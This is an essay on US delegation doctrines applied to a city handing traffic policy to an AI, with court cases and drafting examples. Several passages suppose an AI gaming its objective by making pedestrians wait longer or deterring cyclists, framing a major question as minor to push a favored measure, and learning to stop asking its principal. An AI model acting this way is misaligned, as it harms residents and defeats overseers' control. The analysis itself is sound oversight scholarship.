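Here *I* is the number of serious injuries in a year, *D* is the hours of delay and *C* is the money spent. The weights *a* and *b* are the prices put on an injury and on an hour of delay. Suppose cutting the speed limit across the city would prevent 20 serious injuries and add 1.5 million hours of delay, and new signs cost little enough to ignore. If *b* is 10, the delay costs 15 million. If *a* is 500,000, the safety gain is worth 10 million and the system leaves the limit alone. If *a* is one million, the gain is worth 20 million and the system cuts the limit.

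Whoever picks the weight *a* sets the speed limit, however exact the formula is. If the councillors choose it by a public vote, Coglianese and Lehr have a strong case, because residents can check a published weight far more easily than the word "reasonable". If an engineer chooses it, the precise instructions to the software are the engineer's, and the council has still given no guidance on the hardest question. American courts ask what guidance the legislature gave, so an agency's exact formula would not make up for a statute that contained none.

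An exact formula can also measure the wrong thing. If the city's sensors detect only cars, *D* leaves out the time people spend waiting to cross the road, and the system can improve its score by making them wait longer. It would also score well if cycling became so unpleasant that people gave it up, since fewer cyclists would be injured. Privacy doesn't appear in the formula, so the system would install the face-recognition cameras as soon as they saved more than a million's worth of delay.

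The camera example shows that an objective function states a policy but sets no boundaries, and a court looks for both. Engineers set the boundaries separately, by limiting the options the software may choose from. A system that can only change signal timings has a firm boundary even if its formula is crude, unlike an AI that can order equipment and issue traffic rules.

The city's AI might instead be a language model, which people usually instruct in prose. Engineers also use objective functions to train language models, but those reward things like predicting text or giving answers that people rate highly, and contain no policy for the city's streets. So the city, like a legislature, has to choose words. Gorsuch observes that "just and reasonable" has a settled meaning for public utility rates because of its long history there, but may elsewhere mean little more than "go forth and do good".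 "Reasonable cost" has no comparable history in instructions to an AI.

### The city's second draft

The eight words might well pass the modern federal test. They state a policy and confine it to traffic, and the budget limits what the AI can spend. But the budget doesn't limit what the AI can collect from drivers. To satisfy something closer to Gorsuch's version, the council would have to make the policy choices itself and leave the AI to find facts and fill in details. It might write:

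1. Reduce deaths and serious injuries on the city's streets. Do not lengthen the average journey by more than five percent, counting journeys on foot, by bicycle and by bus as well as by car.
2. Use only signal timings, road markings, street closures of up to 72 hours, and the speed limits that clause 3 allows.
3. Lower the limit on a street from 50 to 30 km/h if hospital records show at least three serious injuries there in the past two years. Otherwise leave the limit alone.
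4. Spend no more than 40 million a year. Do not charge anyone for using a street.
5. Treat every clause as binding. Do not trade one against another.

Most readers would now sort the five measures the same way. The AI may retime the signals (A) and close a street for a weekend (B), as long as journeys stay within the five percent. It may not lower the speed limit citywide (C), though it must lower it on streets with enough injuries. The charge (D) breaks clause 4, and the cameras (E) are not among the permitted means.

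If the council wanted a charge, it could copy *J.W. Hampton* by setting the charge at 4 a day and letting the AI move it between 2 and 6 to keep traffic in the centre at a stated speed. Or it could follow Kagan and allow a charge "sufficient" to pay for the traffic budget. That would rule out the charge in measure D, which would raise 60 million for a budget of 40 million, but only if the AI could not enlarge the budget.

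The second draft still leaves several gaps. The council hasn't defined a serious injury, so it's unclear whether a broken wrist counts. It also hasn't said where one street ends and the next begins, so the AI could apply clause 3 to a quiet road by treating it as part of a dangerous one. The AI could also close the same street repeatedly for 72 hours at a time.

Because the five percent limit applies to the city's average, the AI can choose which neighborhoods bear the delay. Suppose one district accounts for a tenth of all the time people spend travelling. The AI could make every journey there 50 percent longer, leave all other journeys unchanged, and still stay within the limit. The council could easily vote for clause 1 without noticing that it had left this important choice to the AI.

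The council could add a limit for each district, and more as it found other gaps, but a long list of permitted means also goes out of date. Clause 2 would exclude a cheap and harmless safety device invented next year. Congress dealt with the same difficulty in the 1996 statute by fixing the criteria and letting the services change. The council could likewise allow any new measure that the AI can undo within a day, that costs residents nothing and that identifies nobody. It would then have to trust the AI's judgment about whether a measure meets those conditions.

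## Passing a delegated power on to an AI

Suppose the council gives the second draft to a traffic commissioner instead of directly to the AI, and she wants the AI to exercise the power for her. Careful drafting doesn't settle whether she may do that, because the council chose her and said nothing about software.

### A delegate may not delegate

The law of agency starts from the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, or "a delegate may not delegate." A principal who picks an agent relies on that agent's judgment, and a substitute might judge differently. Some American lawyers trace the nondelegation doctrine to the same maxim. CEI, a free-market think tank, argues in a Supreme Court brief that the maxim is part of Article I.

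No government could follow the maxim literally, because the head of a large department can't make every decision personally. It was unclear how far American officials could depart from it until the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* in 2004. In *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, Stephenson (2023) recalls that he found the earlier cases "a confusing mess" when he was a young law clerk.

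Congress told the FCC to decide which parts of their networks established telephone companies must open to new competitors. One test was whether going without a part would "impair" the newcomer. For the switches that connect household calls, the FCC suspected that impairment varied by market. It declared newcomers impaired everywhere but let state commissions make exceptions, with almost unlimited freedom to define each market. A company that objected to a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC did not promise to answer.

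The court struck the arrangement down. It held that federal officials may pass decisions to subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise, but may pass them to outsiders only with affirmative evidence of authority to do so. The government agency remains responsible when a subordinate decides, but responsibility is less clear when an outsider does, and the outsider may also pursue its own aims. The FCC argued that Congress had not forbidden the arrangement, but the court answered that this did not give the agency the power to make it. The court ruled this way even though the outsiders were public bodies with experience of telephone regulation.

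Outsiders may still help in three ways. An official may make her approval depend on someone else's decision, as when the head of a federal seashore required drivers to hold a permit from the neighboring town. She may have an outsider collect facts. She may also take advice, provided she makes the final decision and doesn't merely "rubber-stamp" it. The FCC said the states were only finding facts, but the court disagreed because the states were defining markets and applying an open-ended standard to them.

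### Private parties

Judges have a further worry when the outsider is private. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a statute that let the largest coal producers, in agreements with miners, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the firms they would bind. Congress then rewrote the law so that boards of coal companies could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that version in 1940.

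In *Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same distinction to the private, non-profit company that helps the FCC run its telecommunications fund. The company adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts and estimates what the subsidy programs will cost. The challengers said that it was in effect setting the carriers' payments. The Court found that the FCC was in control because it appoints the company's board, approves its budget, and reviews its projections before setting the rate. The company may not make policy, and if a rule is unclear or doesn't cover a situation, it must ask the FCC rather than settle the point itself. A city could put that last requirement into an AI's instructions almost word for word.

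The private branch of the doctrine is contested. The law firm Venable (2025) notes that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately to doubt it, arguing that nothing in the Constitution's text forbids delegation to private parties. Federal appeals courts also disagree about how much supervision is enough. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes a dispute over a private authority that polices horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The authority can investigate, impose fines and sue, and the FTC can reverse its penalties afterwards. The Fifth Circuit held that this "tail-end" review comes too late, because a penalty takes effect at once unless someone suspends it, and the accused may settle before any review. The Sixth Circuit held that the review was enough to save the statute, partly because the FTC could write rules requiring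 the authority to ask permission first. Petitions to the Supreme Court were pending in September 2026.

The timing matters even more for an AI that closes streets for a weekend, because the closure would be over by the time the commissioner heard an appeal.

### Tool, subordinate or outsider?

If the AI is the commissioner's tool, she delegates nothing by using it. If it is her subordinate, the D.C. Circuit's presumption would let her delegate the decision to it. If it is an outsider, she would need the council's permission.

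A federal court came close to the "tool" answer in May 2026, in a case about grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts how two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, fed descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that hoped to offer visitors an "inclusive" experience. DOGE adopted the outputs wholesale and ended more than 1,400 grants.

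The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this and treated the decisions as DOGE's, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" in a passage quoted by the Free Speech Center. DOGE had picked the software, written the prompt and chosen the criterion. She ruled that the grant terminations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no statutory power to make them. Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* quotes her finding that DOGE, "not the NEH Chairperson or anyone else at NEH", had carried them out.

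Treating the AI as a tool stops officials from blaming their software. It also fits Coglianese and Lehr's case for exact instructions, since a formula written in advance leaves the machine little to decide. But the NEH prompt was not a formula. One staff member testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and, according to the ruling as quoted in Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*, did not have "the slightest idea" how ChatGPT understood it. CBS News adds that the staff admitted they had not examined any of the applications. Nobody in the government had settled what the criterion meant, so ChatGPT's outputs settled it case by case. The state commissions had settled the meaning of "impair" in much the same way, and the D.C. Circuit did not accept that as fact-finding. McMahon used the "instrument" label to decide who had discriminated. If courts also used it to decide whether an official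 had given away her power, no amount of reliance on an AI would count as subdelegation.

An AI is arguably a "subordinate" because the commissioner can instruct it, inspect its work and switch it off, and she remains responsible for what it does. However, the D.C. Circuit's presumption covers a "subordinate federal officer or agency", and a superior can question, discipline or dismiss such people. The Constitution also prescribes how anyone who holds a continuing office and exercises significant federal authority must be appointed. Nobody appoints an AI to an office, so extending the presumption to software would give it an officer's power without the process that makes officers answerable.

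The D.C. Circuit's reasons for distrusting outsiders apply fairly well to an AI. A company trained it for many customers, and it may follow the council's aims imperfectly in ways the commissioner can't see. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the state commissions had legal powers and political interests of their own, and an AI has no legal powers. Even so, treating the AI as an outsider seems safest when drafting a mandate. The AI could still count cars, model a closure and recommend a speed limit, but the commissioner could not hand it the decision unless the council had said she could.

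### Is the vendor a delegate?

A company that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of customers does not make decisions about the city's streets, just as a spreadsheet maker does not set the city's budget. But if the vendor ran the traffic system itself and chose how many hours of delay to accept for each injury avoided, it would be deciding more than the FCC's private company, which works within rules the FCC has written. The city would also lack the control over the vendor's board and budget that the FCC has over the company's.

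Courts sometimes treat a nominally private company as part of the government, as they did with Amtrak. According to the Congressional Research Service, they look at whether the government created the company, gave it public objectives and kept the power to appoint most of its directors. An ordinary AI vendor would count as private under that test. The concern from *Carter Coal* would arise if the vendor stood to gain from the AI's choices. For example, a firm that also sold face-recognition cameras would profit whenever its traffic AI recommended measure E.

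Vendors also update their models. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would specify when an update amounts to amending the rule the system applies and so needs a new public procedure. Without something like it, an update could change the city's traffic policy without anyone at the company intending it or anyone at the city noticing.

### Approval at volume

The commissioner might avoid the problem by signing every order herself, but the law is unsettled on how much thought her signature requires. The D.C. Circuit ruled out rubber-stamping. When the challengers in *Consumers' Research* accused the FCC of rubber-stamping, the Supreme Court replied that it is enough if a private recommendation cannot take effect without the government agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The rulings are compatible because the D.C. Circuit was interpreting what Congress had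 authorized, while the Supreme Court was deciding what the Constitution forbids. A federal official who rubber-stamps every order might therefore satisfy the Constitution but still exceed her statutory authority.

Justice Kagan applied the lenient standard because an approval rate is hard to interpret. The FCC may have rarely changed the published projections because it wasn't paying attention, because the company had discussed its drafts with the FCC beforehand, or because the task was so narrow that there was little to dispute.

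Her caution is sound, but it applies in both directions. Suppose the commissioner reviews 1,000 of the AI's orders and rejects ten. If those were the only bad orders, her review was perfect. If 100 were bad, she let at least ninety through. Her approval rate is 99 percent in both cases. People also tend to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it (psychologists call this automation bias), and the approval rate doesn't show whether she did so.

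The city could find out by planting errors. Suppose it slips fifty bad orders into her queue and she catches ten, or one in five. If she catches real errors at the same rate and never rejects a good order, the ten real orders she rejected imply about fifty bad ones, of which she approved forty. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so this is only an estimate, but it measures her review directly.

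The commissioner's time is also limited. Deciding 240 orders at two minutes each would take a full eight-hour day, and a law requiring a human decision doesn't provide more time. The commissioner could do better by deciding fewer, larger questions, such as whether to approve a signal plan for a whole district, and letting the AI calculate timings within that plan. The FCC does something close to this when it writes the rules for its programs and leaves the estimates to the company.

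She should be careful about copying the FCC's procedure, though. The FCC publishes the carriers' rate and then has 14 days to change it before the rate is "deemed approved". The Court accepted this because the FCC had already reviewed the projections and set the rate itself. If the AI's orders took effect whenever the commissioner failed to object within an hour, her silence would be their only approval.

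### Who decides when governments draft with AI

In the best-documented attempt to write federal rules with AI, officials keep the formal decision. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from internal records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The presenter at a December demonstration said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. One employee understood the staff's job would be to "proofread this machine product". The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, "We want good enough," and wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days.

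The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. One attendee at the demonstration recalled that Gemini's sample document lacked the text of the regulation. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to catch mistakes. Officials will presumably sign whatever rules result. It is unclear from ProPublica's account how much of the policy they will have chosen and how much they will have accepted because it was in the draft.

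*DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the department was using AI to summarize the tens of thousands of public comments it receives on complex rules. This more modest use looks like permissible fact-gathering, but an official who reads only the summary can't respond to an objection the AI left out.

ProPublica also describes a larger DOGE plan, set out in a leaked 2025 presentation, to use AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, with software drafting the documents and lawyers editing them. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials warn courts may overturn actions made this way. Federal rules must rest on reasoned decision-making, and an official who can't explain a draft will struggle to defend it even if she was allowed to use the software.

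Legislators use AI too. The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, a Russian summary of Politico's reporting, describes congressional staff and lobbyists who draft bills with ChatGPT and Claude and leave the House's lawyers to fix them. One interviewee explained that a bill defining "state" as one of the fifty states would exclude the District of Columbia and Indian reservations from a federal program. Members of Congress still vote on every bill, and no bill that has reached a vote is known to be wholly AI-written. But a member who votes for a bill without noticing such a definition approves an exclusion that perhaps nobody chose.

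Showing who decided requires keeping the evidence. The plaintiffs in the NEH case could prove what happened because they had the prompt and ChatGPT's answers. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that the National Archives has since advised that officials who use AI for "personal convenience" need not follow the rules on keeping records. Caputo proposes that government agencies keep a dossier on each AI system behind an official action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring, and the version in use. For the commissioner's orders, the city would also need the AI's original draft and a record of what she changed.

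## Recognising a major question

Even with the council's permission and a careful mandate, the commissioner's AI may claim a power that nobody meant to grant. When a government agency claims such a power, American judges applying the major-questions doctrine require clear authorization only if the question is major. Chen and Estreicher (2024), in *The New Nondelegation*, observe that an agency can rarely meet this requirement, so whether the question is major may decide the case. The Supreme Court has never defined a major question, so lawyers have to work from the facts that the justices stressed in earlier cases.

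*The Major Questions Doctrine* (Levin, 2024) begins the doctrine's history with *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). In that case, five justices refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco as a "drug". They explained that in "extraordinary cases" they would hesitate to find such a large power in general wording.

The Court's standard formula comes from *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), where it said it expects Congress to speak clearly when giving an agency decisions of vast "economic and political significance". The EPA had read "air pollutant" in the Clean Air Act's permit rules to include greenhouse gases. Under that reading, so many small businesses would have needed permits that the EPA raised the statute's emission thresholds to spare them. The Court rejected both the reading and the new thresholds. It was wary of an agency that finds an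 "unheralded power" in an old statute and uses it to regulate a large part of the economy.

### Evictions and vaccines

In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress banned evictions for 120 days from homes that had benefited from federal assistance. After the ban expired, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency, imposed its own ban on evictions from nearly all rented homes. The agency relied on a power to make regulations "necessary to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases". The ban fitted those words because people who lose their homes may crowd in with relatives and infect them.

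In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Court allowed evictions to resume, ruling six days after the landlords applied and without oral argument. The majority thought the statute covered only measures that act directly on the disease, since its next sentence lists measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. Even if the text had been ambiguous, the majority added, the "sheer scope" of the claimed power would have counted against the CDC.

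To show that scope, the justices noted that the ban applied to at least 80 percent of the country and up to 17 million tenants, and they put its economic impact at nearly $50 billion. A landlord who broke it risked a fine of up to $250,000 and a year in jail. No earlier CDC regulation had come close to it in size, Congress had not renewed its own ban, and relations between landlords and tenants normally belong to state law. The majority also could not see what the CDC's reading would exclude. It suggested that if the CDC could ban evictions, the agency might also order free grocery deliveries for the sick or free computers for people working from home.

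Five months later the Court decided *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (*NFIB*, 2022). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had told employers with at least 100 employees to require workers to get vaccinated or to take a weekly test and wear a mask. The rule covered about 84 million people. OSHA's statute allows standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment".

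Six justices blocked the rule. They described the virus as a day-to-day danger, like crime or air pollution, and reasoned that regulating it took OSHA beyond workplace safety into general public health. OSHA had never adopted a rule of this kind in half a century, and Congress had passed major pandemic laws without including such a measure. The three dissenters replied that nothing in the statute limits OSHA to dangers that exist only at work.

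On the same day, the Court reached the opposite result in *Biden v. Missouri*. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had ordered hospitals and other facilities in Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, to have their staff vaccinated, with a few exemptions. The statute let him set conditions that he found necessary for patients' health and safety. Justice Thomas, writing for four dissenters, invoked the major-questions doctrine because the rule would force "millions of healthcare workers" to choose between the vaccine and their jobs. The majority didn't respond to this argument, but held that the rule fell squarely within the Secretary's responsibilities and was consistent with past practice.

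The number of people affected does not explain the different results, because no justice drew a line between 84 million people and several million. Neither vaccine requirement was obviously more controversial than the other. The source of the Secretary's leverage does not clearly explain the results either. He only attached a condition to federal money, which a hospital could in theory refuse, but in its student-debt decision the following year, the Court declined to exempt decisions about public money from the doctrine.

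The better explanation is that the Secretary was doing his usual job. Keeping infections away from patients is a central purpose of the conditions he sets for hospitals, whereas OSHA was addressing a danger that people face everywhere. Novelty also mattered, but only in degree, because the majority acknowledged that the Secretary's rule went further than his earlier ones.

The contrast has limited significance because only two justices voted to block one rule and allow the other. Three would have allowed both, and four would have blocked both. Levin adds that the majority never explained whether the Secretary's rule raised no major question or whether the statute authorized it clearly enough. He suspects that the justices, who were deciding both cases in a hurry, did not consider the point.

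### Coal plants and student loans

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets limits for existing power plants that reflect the "best system of emission reduction". For many years it did this by requiring better equipment at each plant. In its 2015 Clean Power Plan, the EPA still asked coal plants to burn coal more efficiently, but it expected most of the reduction to come from replacing coal with gas and replacing both with wind and solar power. A plant's owner could comply by generating less electricity, building or subsidizing cleaner plants, or buying emission allowances.

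The EPA estimated that dozens of coal plants would close and that coal's share of the country's electricity would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030. The government's energy forecasters expected retail electricity prices to rise by 10 percent in many states and national output to be at least a trillion dollars lower by 2040.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), six justices held that the EPA could not base emissions limits on shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the statute's word "system" could, by definition, include such a shift. He still found a major question, for reasons that went well beyond the billions of dollars in compliance costs. The EPA had found a new power in an "ancillary provision" that it had rarely used. Congress had "conspicuously and repeatedly declined" to order such a shift itself, and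 the country was still debating it. Roberts also doubted that Congress had left it to the EPA alone to decide how Americans get their energy, which involves much more than pollution.

*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a statute that lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules on student aid during a war or national emergency. The Secretary tried to use it to cancel about $430 billion of student debt because of the pandemic, which would have cleared the entire balances of 20 million borrowers. Earlier Secretaries had used the statute only for minor and mostly procedural changes.

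Roberts, again writing for six justices, relied mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words, since "modify" usually means to adjust modestly. He gave the major-questions doctrine as a further ground. Besides the cost and the lack of precedent, he cited the many failed bills to forgive student loans and the "earnest and profound debate" about them. Congress had passed the statute with hardly any opposition, which suggested to him that its members had not imagined using it for something so divisive. He also counted control of public spending among Congress's most important powers.

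Student loans are the Education Department's business, and the power to waive or modify was the main point of the statute. The dissenters stressed both facts. Levin concludes that a question can be major even if the agency stays within its own field and relies on a central provision.

### Tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency. In 2025 President Trump relied on those two words, which are sixteen words apart in the statute, to impose tariffs of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. He changed the rates often. Within about a week, he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 and then to 125 percent, which brought the total on most of them to 145 percent. Levin, in The Regulatory Review, puts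 the amount collected before the ruling at more than $200 billion.

In *Learning Resources* (February 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that the part of Roberts's opinion on the major-questions doctrine, which only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined, is not binding precedent. That part is still useful as the latest list, from the doctrine's supporters, of signs that a question is major.

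Roberts took his figures from the government's own brief, which said that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and that trade agreements reached because of them could be worth $15 trillion. He wrote that those sums "dwarf" the stakes in the earlier cases. Projections by a program's advocates are poor evidence of what it will achieve, but they show how much power the advocates think they are using.

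Earlier Presidents had often used the 1977 statute, but never for tariffs. The nearest precedent was President Nixon's 1971 import surcharge of 10 percent, which had many exceptions and lasted less than five months. His lawyers defended it under an older statute only after importers sued.

Roberts gave special weight to the kind of power involved. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and a tariff is a tax. When Congress has delegated that power to the President, it has usually set limits, such as a maximum rate of 15 percent and a maximum duration of 150 days.

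The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergencies or foreign affairs, where a President needs room to act. Roberts disagreed, writing, "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." He said the Constitution gives the President no share of the tariff power in peacetime. He also warned that officials with emergency powers tend to declare emergencies, and noted that dozens declared under the 1977 statute are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

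### The signs side by side

In most of these cases the agency's reading was at least possible. Chen and Estreicher sort the statutes into those with an open standard, such as "necessary", and those that use a word with a wide and a narrow meaning, such as "system" or "modify". Since either kind of wording could stretch to cover the agency's measure, the justices looked for reasons to think Congress had not meant it to.

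Six signs of a major question recur: the measure costs a great deal or affects very many people; the public is divided over it; the agency is using an old power in a new way; the agency has strayed from the field it knows; Congress has considered something similar and declined to enact it; and the Constitution gives the power in question to Congress.

In the table, "yes" means that the Court's opinion relied on the sign. For *Learning Resources* it means that Roberts's three-justice opinion did.

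| Case | Cost or numbers | Public controversy | New use of old power | Outside usual field | Congress had declined | Congress's own power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Utility Air* (2014) | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | Rejected |
| *Alabama Realtors* (2021) | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Rejected |
| *NFIB* (2022) | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Rejected |
| *Missouri* (2022) | Dissent only | – | – | – | – | – | Allowed |
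| *West Virginia* (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Rejected |
| *Nebraska* (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| *Learning Resources* (2026) | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Rejected |

All six measures that the Court rejected were both large and new, and no other sign appears in all six cases. But seven cases are a small sample, and an unusual one, because small disputes rarely reach the Supreme Court. No sign appears alone, so the table can't show whether any would be enough by itself.

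Some of the signs also overlap. Bills on a divisive subject tend to fail, so failed bills and public controversy may both reflect the same disagreement. Someone who simply counted the signs would then count that disagreement twice.

### No thresholds and no weights

Levin objects that the list has no clear limits. The Court has never explained how large an effect must be to count as "vast", or whether political importance is enough without a large economic effect. In *West Virginia*, Roberts cited as an earlier example *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), in which the Attorney General had tried to stop doctors from helping patients to end their lives. That case raised a grave moral question, but its economic effect was clearly not vast.

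Levin also cannot find any sentence in the Court's opinions that describes a question as not major. He asks whether *Missouri* was really less consequential than the cases in which the Court applied the doctrine, and asks the same about *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which let the EPA regulate greenhouse gases from new cars.

Justice Gorsuch came closest to setting thresholds, in his concurrence in *West Virginia*. He would find a major question if an agency tries to regulate "a significant portion of the American economy", require billions of dollars in private spending, or end an earnest and profound public debate, and possibly if it intrudes on an area of state law. Levin replies that many of the Court's cases each year involve earnest debate, and asks how a judge would tell an earnest debate from a "calculated and shallow" one. A threshold in the billions is clearer, but it would cover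 a lot of routine regulation. Chen and Estreicher, who defend the doctrine, point out that refitting factories to comply with EPA or OSHA rules is always expensive and that every step the Federal Reserve takes affects the whole economy.

The Court has not explained how the signs combine, either. Some commentators think *West Virginia* requires a vast effect together with a further sign, such as novelty, but Levin finds no express endorsement of that reading. In 2026 he still described the doctrine as covering rules with vast consequences "at least if—or perhaps especially if" they extend an agency's reach in a new direction. An expensive rule of a familiar kind could be major if novelty merely adds weight, but not if novelty is required.

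A failed bill is a particularly weak sign of a major question. Gorsuch suspects that an agency acting after Congress has rejected a similar bill is trying to get around the legislature. But members may vote against a bill because they think the agency already has the power, or because they dislike some other clause. Levin adds that using this sign gives officials a reason not to ask Congress for help, since a failed request may later count against them in court. If a principal applied the same sign to an AI, so that every refused request made its later actions suspect, an AI trained to get its measures through might learn to stop asking.

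Justice Kagan's dissents show that judges can also disagree about whether a sign is present. In *West Virginia*, Roberts saw an environmental regulator making energy policy, while Kagan saw the EPA controlling air pollution from power plants, a task squarely within its expertise. In *NFIB*, the justices divided similarly over whether a virus that spreads at work is a workplace hazard. The answer depends on how broadly the judge describes the agency's field, and the doctrine has no rule for choosing the right description. The city would have the same problem with its daily charge, which an engineer would call traffic management and a driver would call a tax.

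Kagan thinks this freedom lets judges act as policymakers. In *Nebraska* she wrote that a Court that refuses to give a delegation its full scope becomes "the arbiter—indeed, the maker—of national policy". Her criticism would apply even if the signs were clearer, because she thinks Congress often uses broad language on purpose. Other critics argue from this that the doctrine favors inaction.

Even a judge who helped to build the doctrine has admitted that it is vague. In 2017, the D.C. Circuit upheld an FCC rule that made internet providers treat all traffic alike. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented because he thought the rule was major, although he called an earlier, lighter FCC rule on the same subject "ordinary". He conceded that the test has "a bit of a 'know it when you see it' quality". Levin reports that litigants now invoke the doctrine widely because its boundaries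 are unclear and they have nothing to lose by trying.

A vague limit would probably do more harm when applied to an AI than to an agency. Judges decide whether a question is major after the agency has acted and after hearing both sides. The city's AI would have to recognise a major question before acting, usually with no opponent to point it out. If the AI also favored the measure, it could easily describe the question in a way that made it look minor.

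### Can judges draw a principled line?

Chen and Estreicher accept that more guidance would help, but they deny that the doctrine leaves judges free to follow their own preferences. They think judges will probably decide most cases by asking whether the agency's action is "unheralded" in light of its past practice and whether it would transform the agency's authority. Judges can answer the first question from the record of earlier regulations. To answer the second, they have to work out the boundaries of a statute, as they do in every dispute about its meaning.

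On this view, cost is only a reason to look more closely. Chen and Estreicher tentatively suggest that courts should hesitate to apply the doctrine if an agency can point to similar earlier regulations. That would protect the costly but routine work of the EPA or the Federal Reserve.

Defenders who see the major-questions doctrine as a way of enforcing the nondelegation doctrine also answer the complaint that the line between major and minor questions is blurred. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a larger power needs more guidance, and they expect the major-questions doctrine to work on the same sliding scale. In the litigation over OSHA's vaccine rule, an appeals judge wrote that "[w]hen much is sought from a statute, much must be shown." If the underlying principle is a matter of degree, a sharp line would be artificial. This is a reasonable defense of some vagueness, but a judge must still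 decide where on the scale a particular measure falls.

Their two questions fit the results. Every measure the Court rejected went well beyond past practice, while the majority in *Missouri* found enough continuity with it. This is weak support, because Chen and Estreicher already knew most of the outcomes when they proposed the questions. *Learning Resources* came later and is a fairer test. Tariffs under the 1977 statute were both unheralded and transformative, so the two questions point to the Court's result. But three of the six justices in the majority reached it without the doctrine, and Levin sees nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that he would have decided differently without it.

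Past practice is also less objective than it looks, because a judge has to choose how broadly to describe the earlier regulations before comparing a new one with them. The Secretary in *Missouri* had plenty of experience setting infection-control rules for hospitals, but much less requiring vaccination across the whole health service. Kagan's dissents showed the same difficulty in judging an agency's field.

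Any test based on past practice is also hard to apply to a new AI, which has no past practice. Judged by its own record, the city's AI would be doing something unheralded when it retimed its first traffic signal. The city could instead compare the AI's measures with what its human traffic engineers had done under similar instructions. The engineers have presumably retimed signals for decades, so the AI could go ahead with measure A. The comparison would work less well for measures that no engineer could have carried out, such as adjusting every signal in the city every few seconds, because such measures might be new without being important.

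## Deciding what counts as clear authorization

If the commissioner's AI recognises that a charge on drivers is a major question, it still has to decide whether the council's words permit one. The justices who ruled against the President's tariffs in *Learning Resources* gave three different answers on how plain such words must be.

### Where Roberts had six votes and where he had three

Six justices supported the parts of Chief Justice Roberts's main opinion that set out the facts, trace the taxing power to Congress and interpret the words "regulate" and "importation". Only three supported the part on the major-questions doctrine and the short conclusion, in which Roberts requires clear authorization for so broad a power.

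Six justices read the statute without using a special rule. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the statute lists nine things the President may do to foreign trade, such as "block" or "prohibit" it, but doesn't mention tariffs or duties. Congress has also let the Securities and Exchange Commission "regulate" trading in securities, yet the government conceded that the Commission can't tax trades. The government could not name a statute in which the power to regulate includes the power to tax. The President's reading would also have made the statute partly unconstitutional, because the same verbs apply to exports and the Constitution forbids taxing them.

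### Gorsuch, Barrett and Kagan

Justice Gorsuch wants clear words even when the ordinary meaning of a statute would cover the power. He admits that the plain text often favored the agencies in the earlier cases. In the tobacco case, nicotine fit the statute's definition of a drug (anything, other than food, intended to affect the functions of the body), yet the agency lost. He thinks only a rule from outside the statute can explain such results. The Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, so an official who claims an extraordinary share of it must show that Congress handed it over, and loses if there is doubt. Gorsuch calls this rule "pro-Congress" and denies that it is hostile to agencies.

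Justice Barrett treats the importance of a power as part of the context a sensible reader uses to interpret a text. A reader who knows that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress will expect Congress to make the biggest choices itself, and will hesitate to read a vague phrase as delegating them. But clues short of an express grant can overcome that hesitation. If the Constitution allows Congress to grant a power, she asks, "who are we to get in the way?" She objects that judges who reject the most natural reading in order to protect Congress are making policy.

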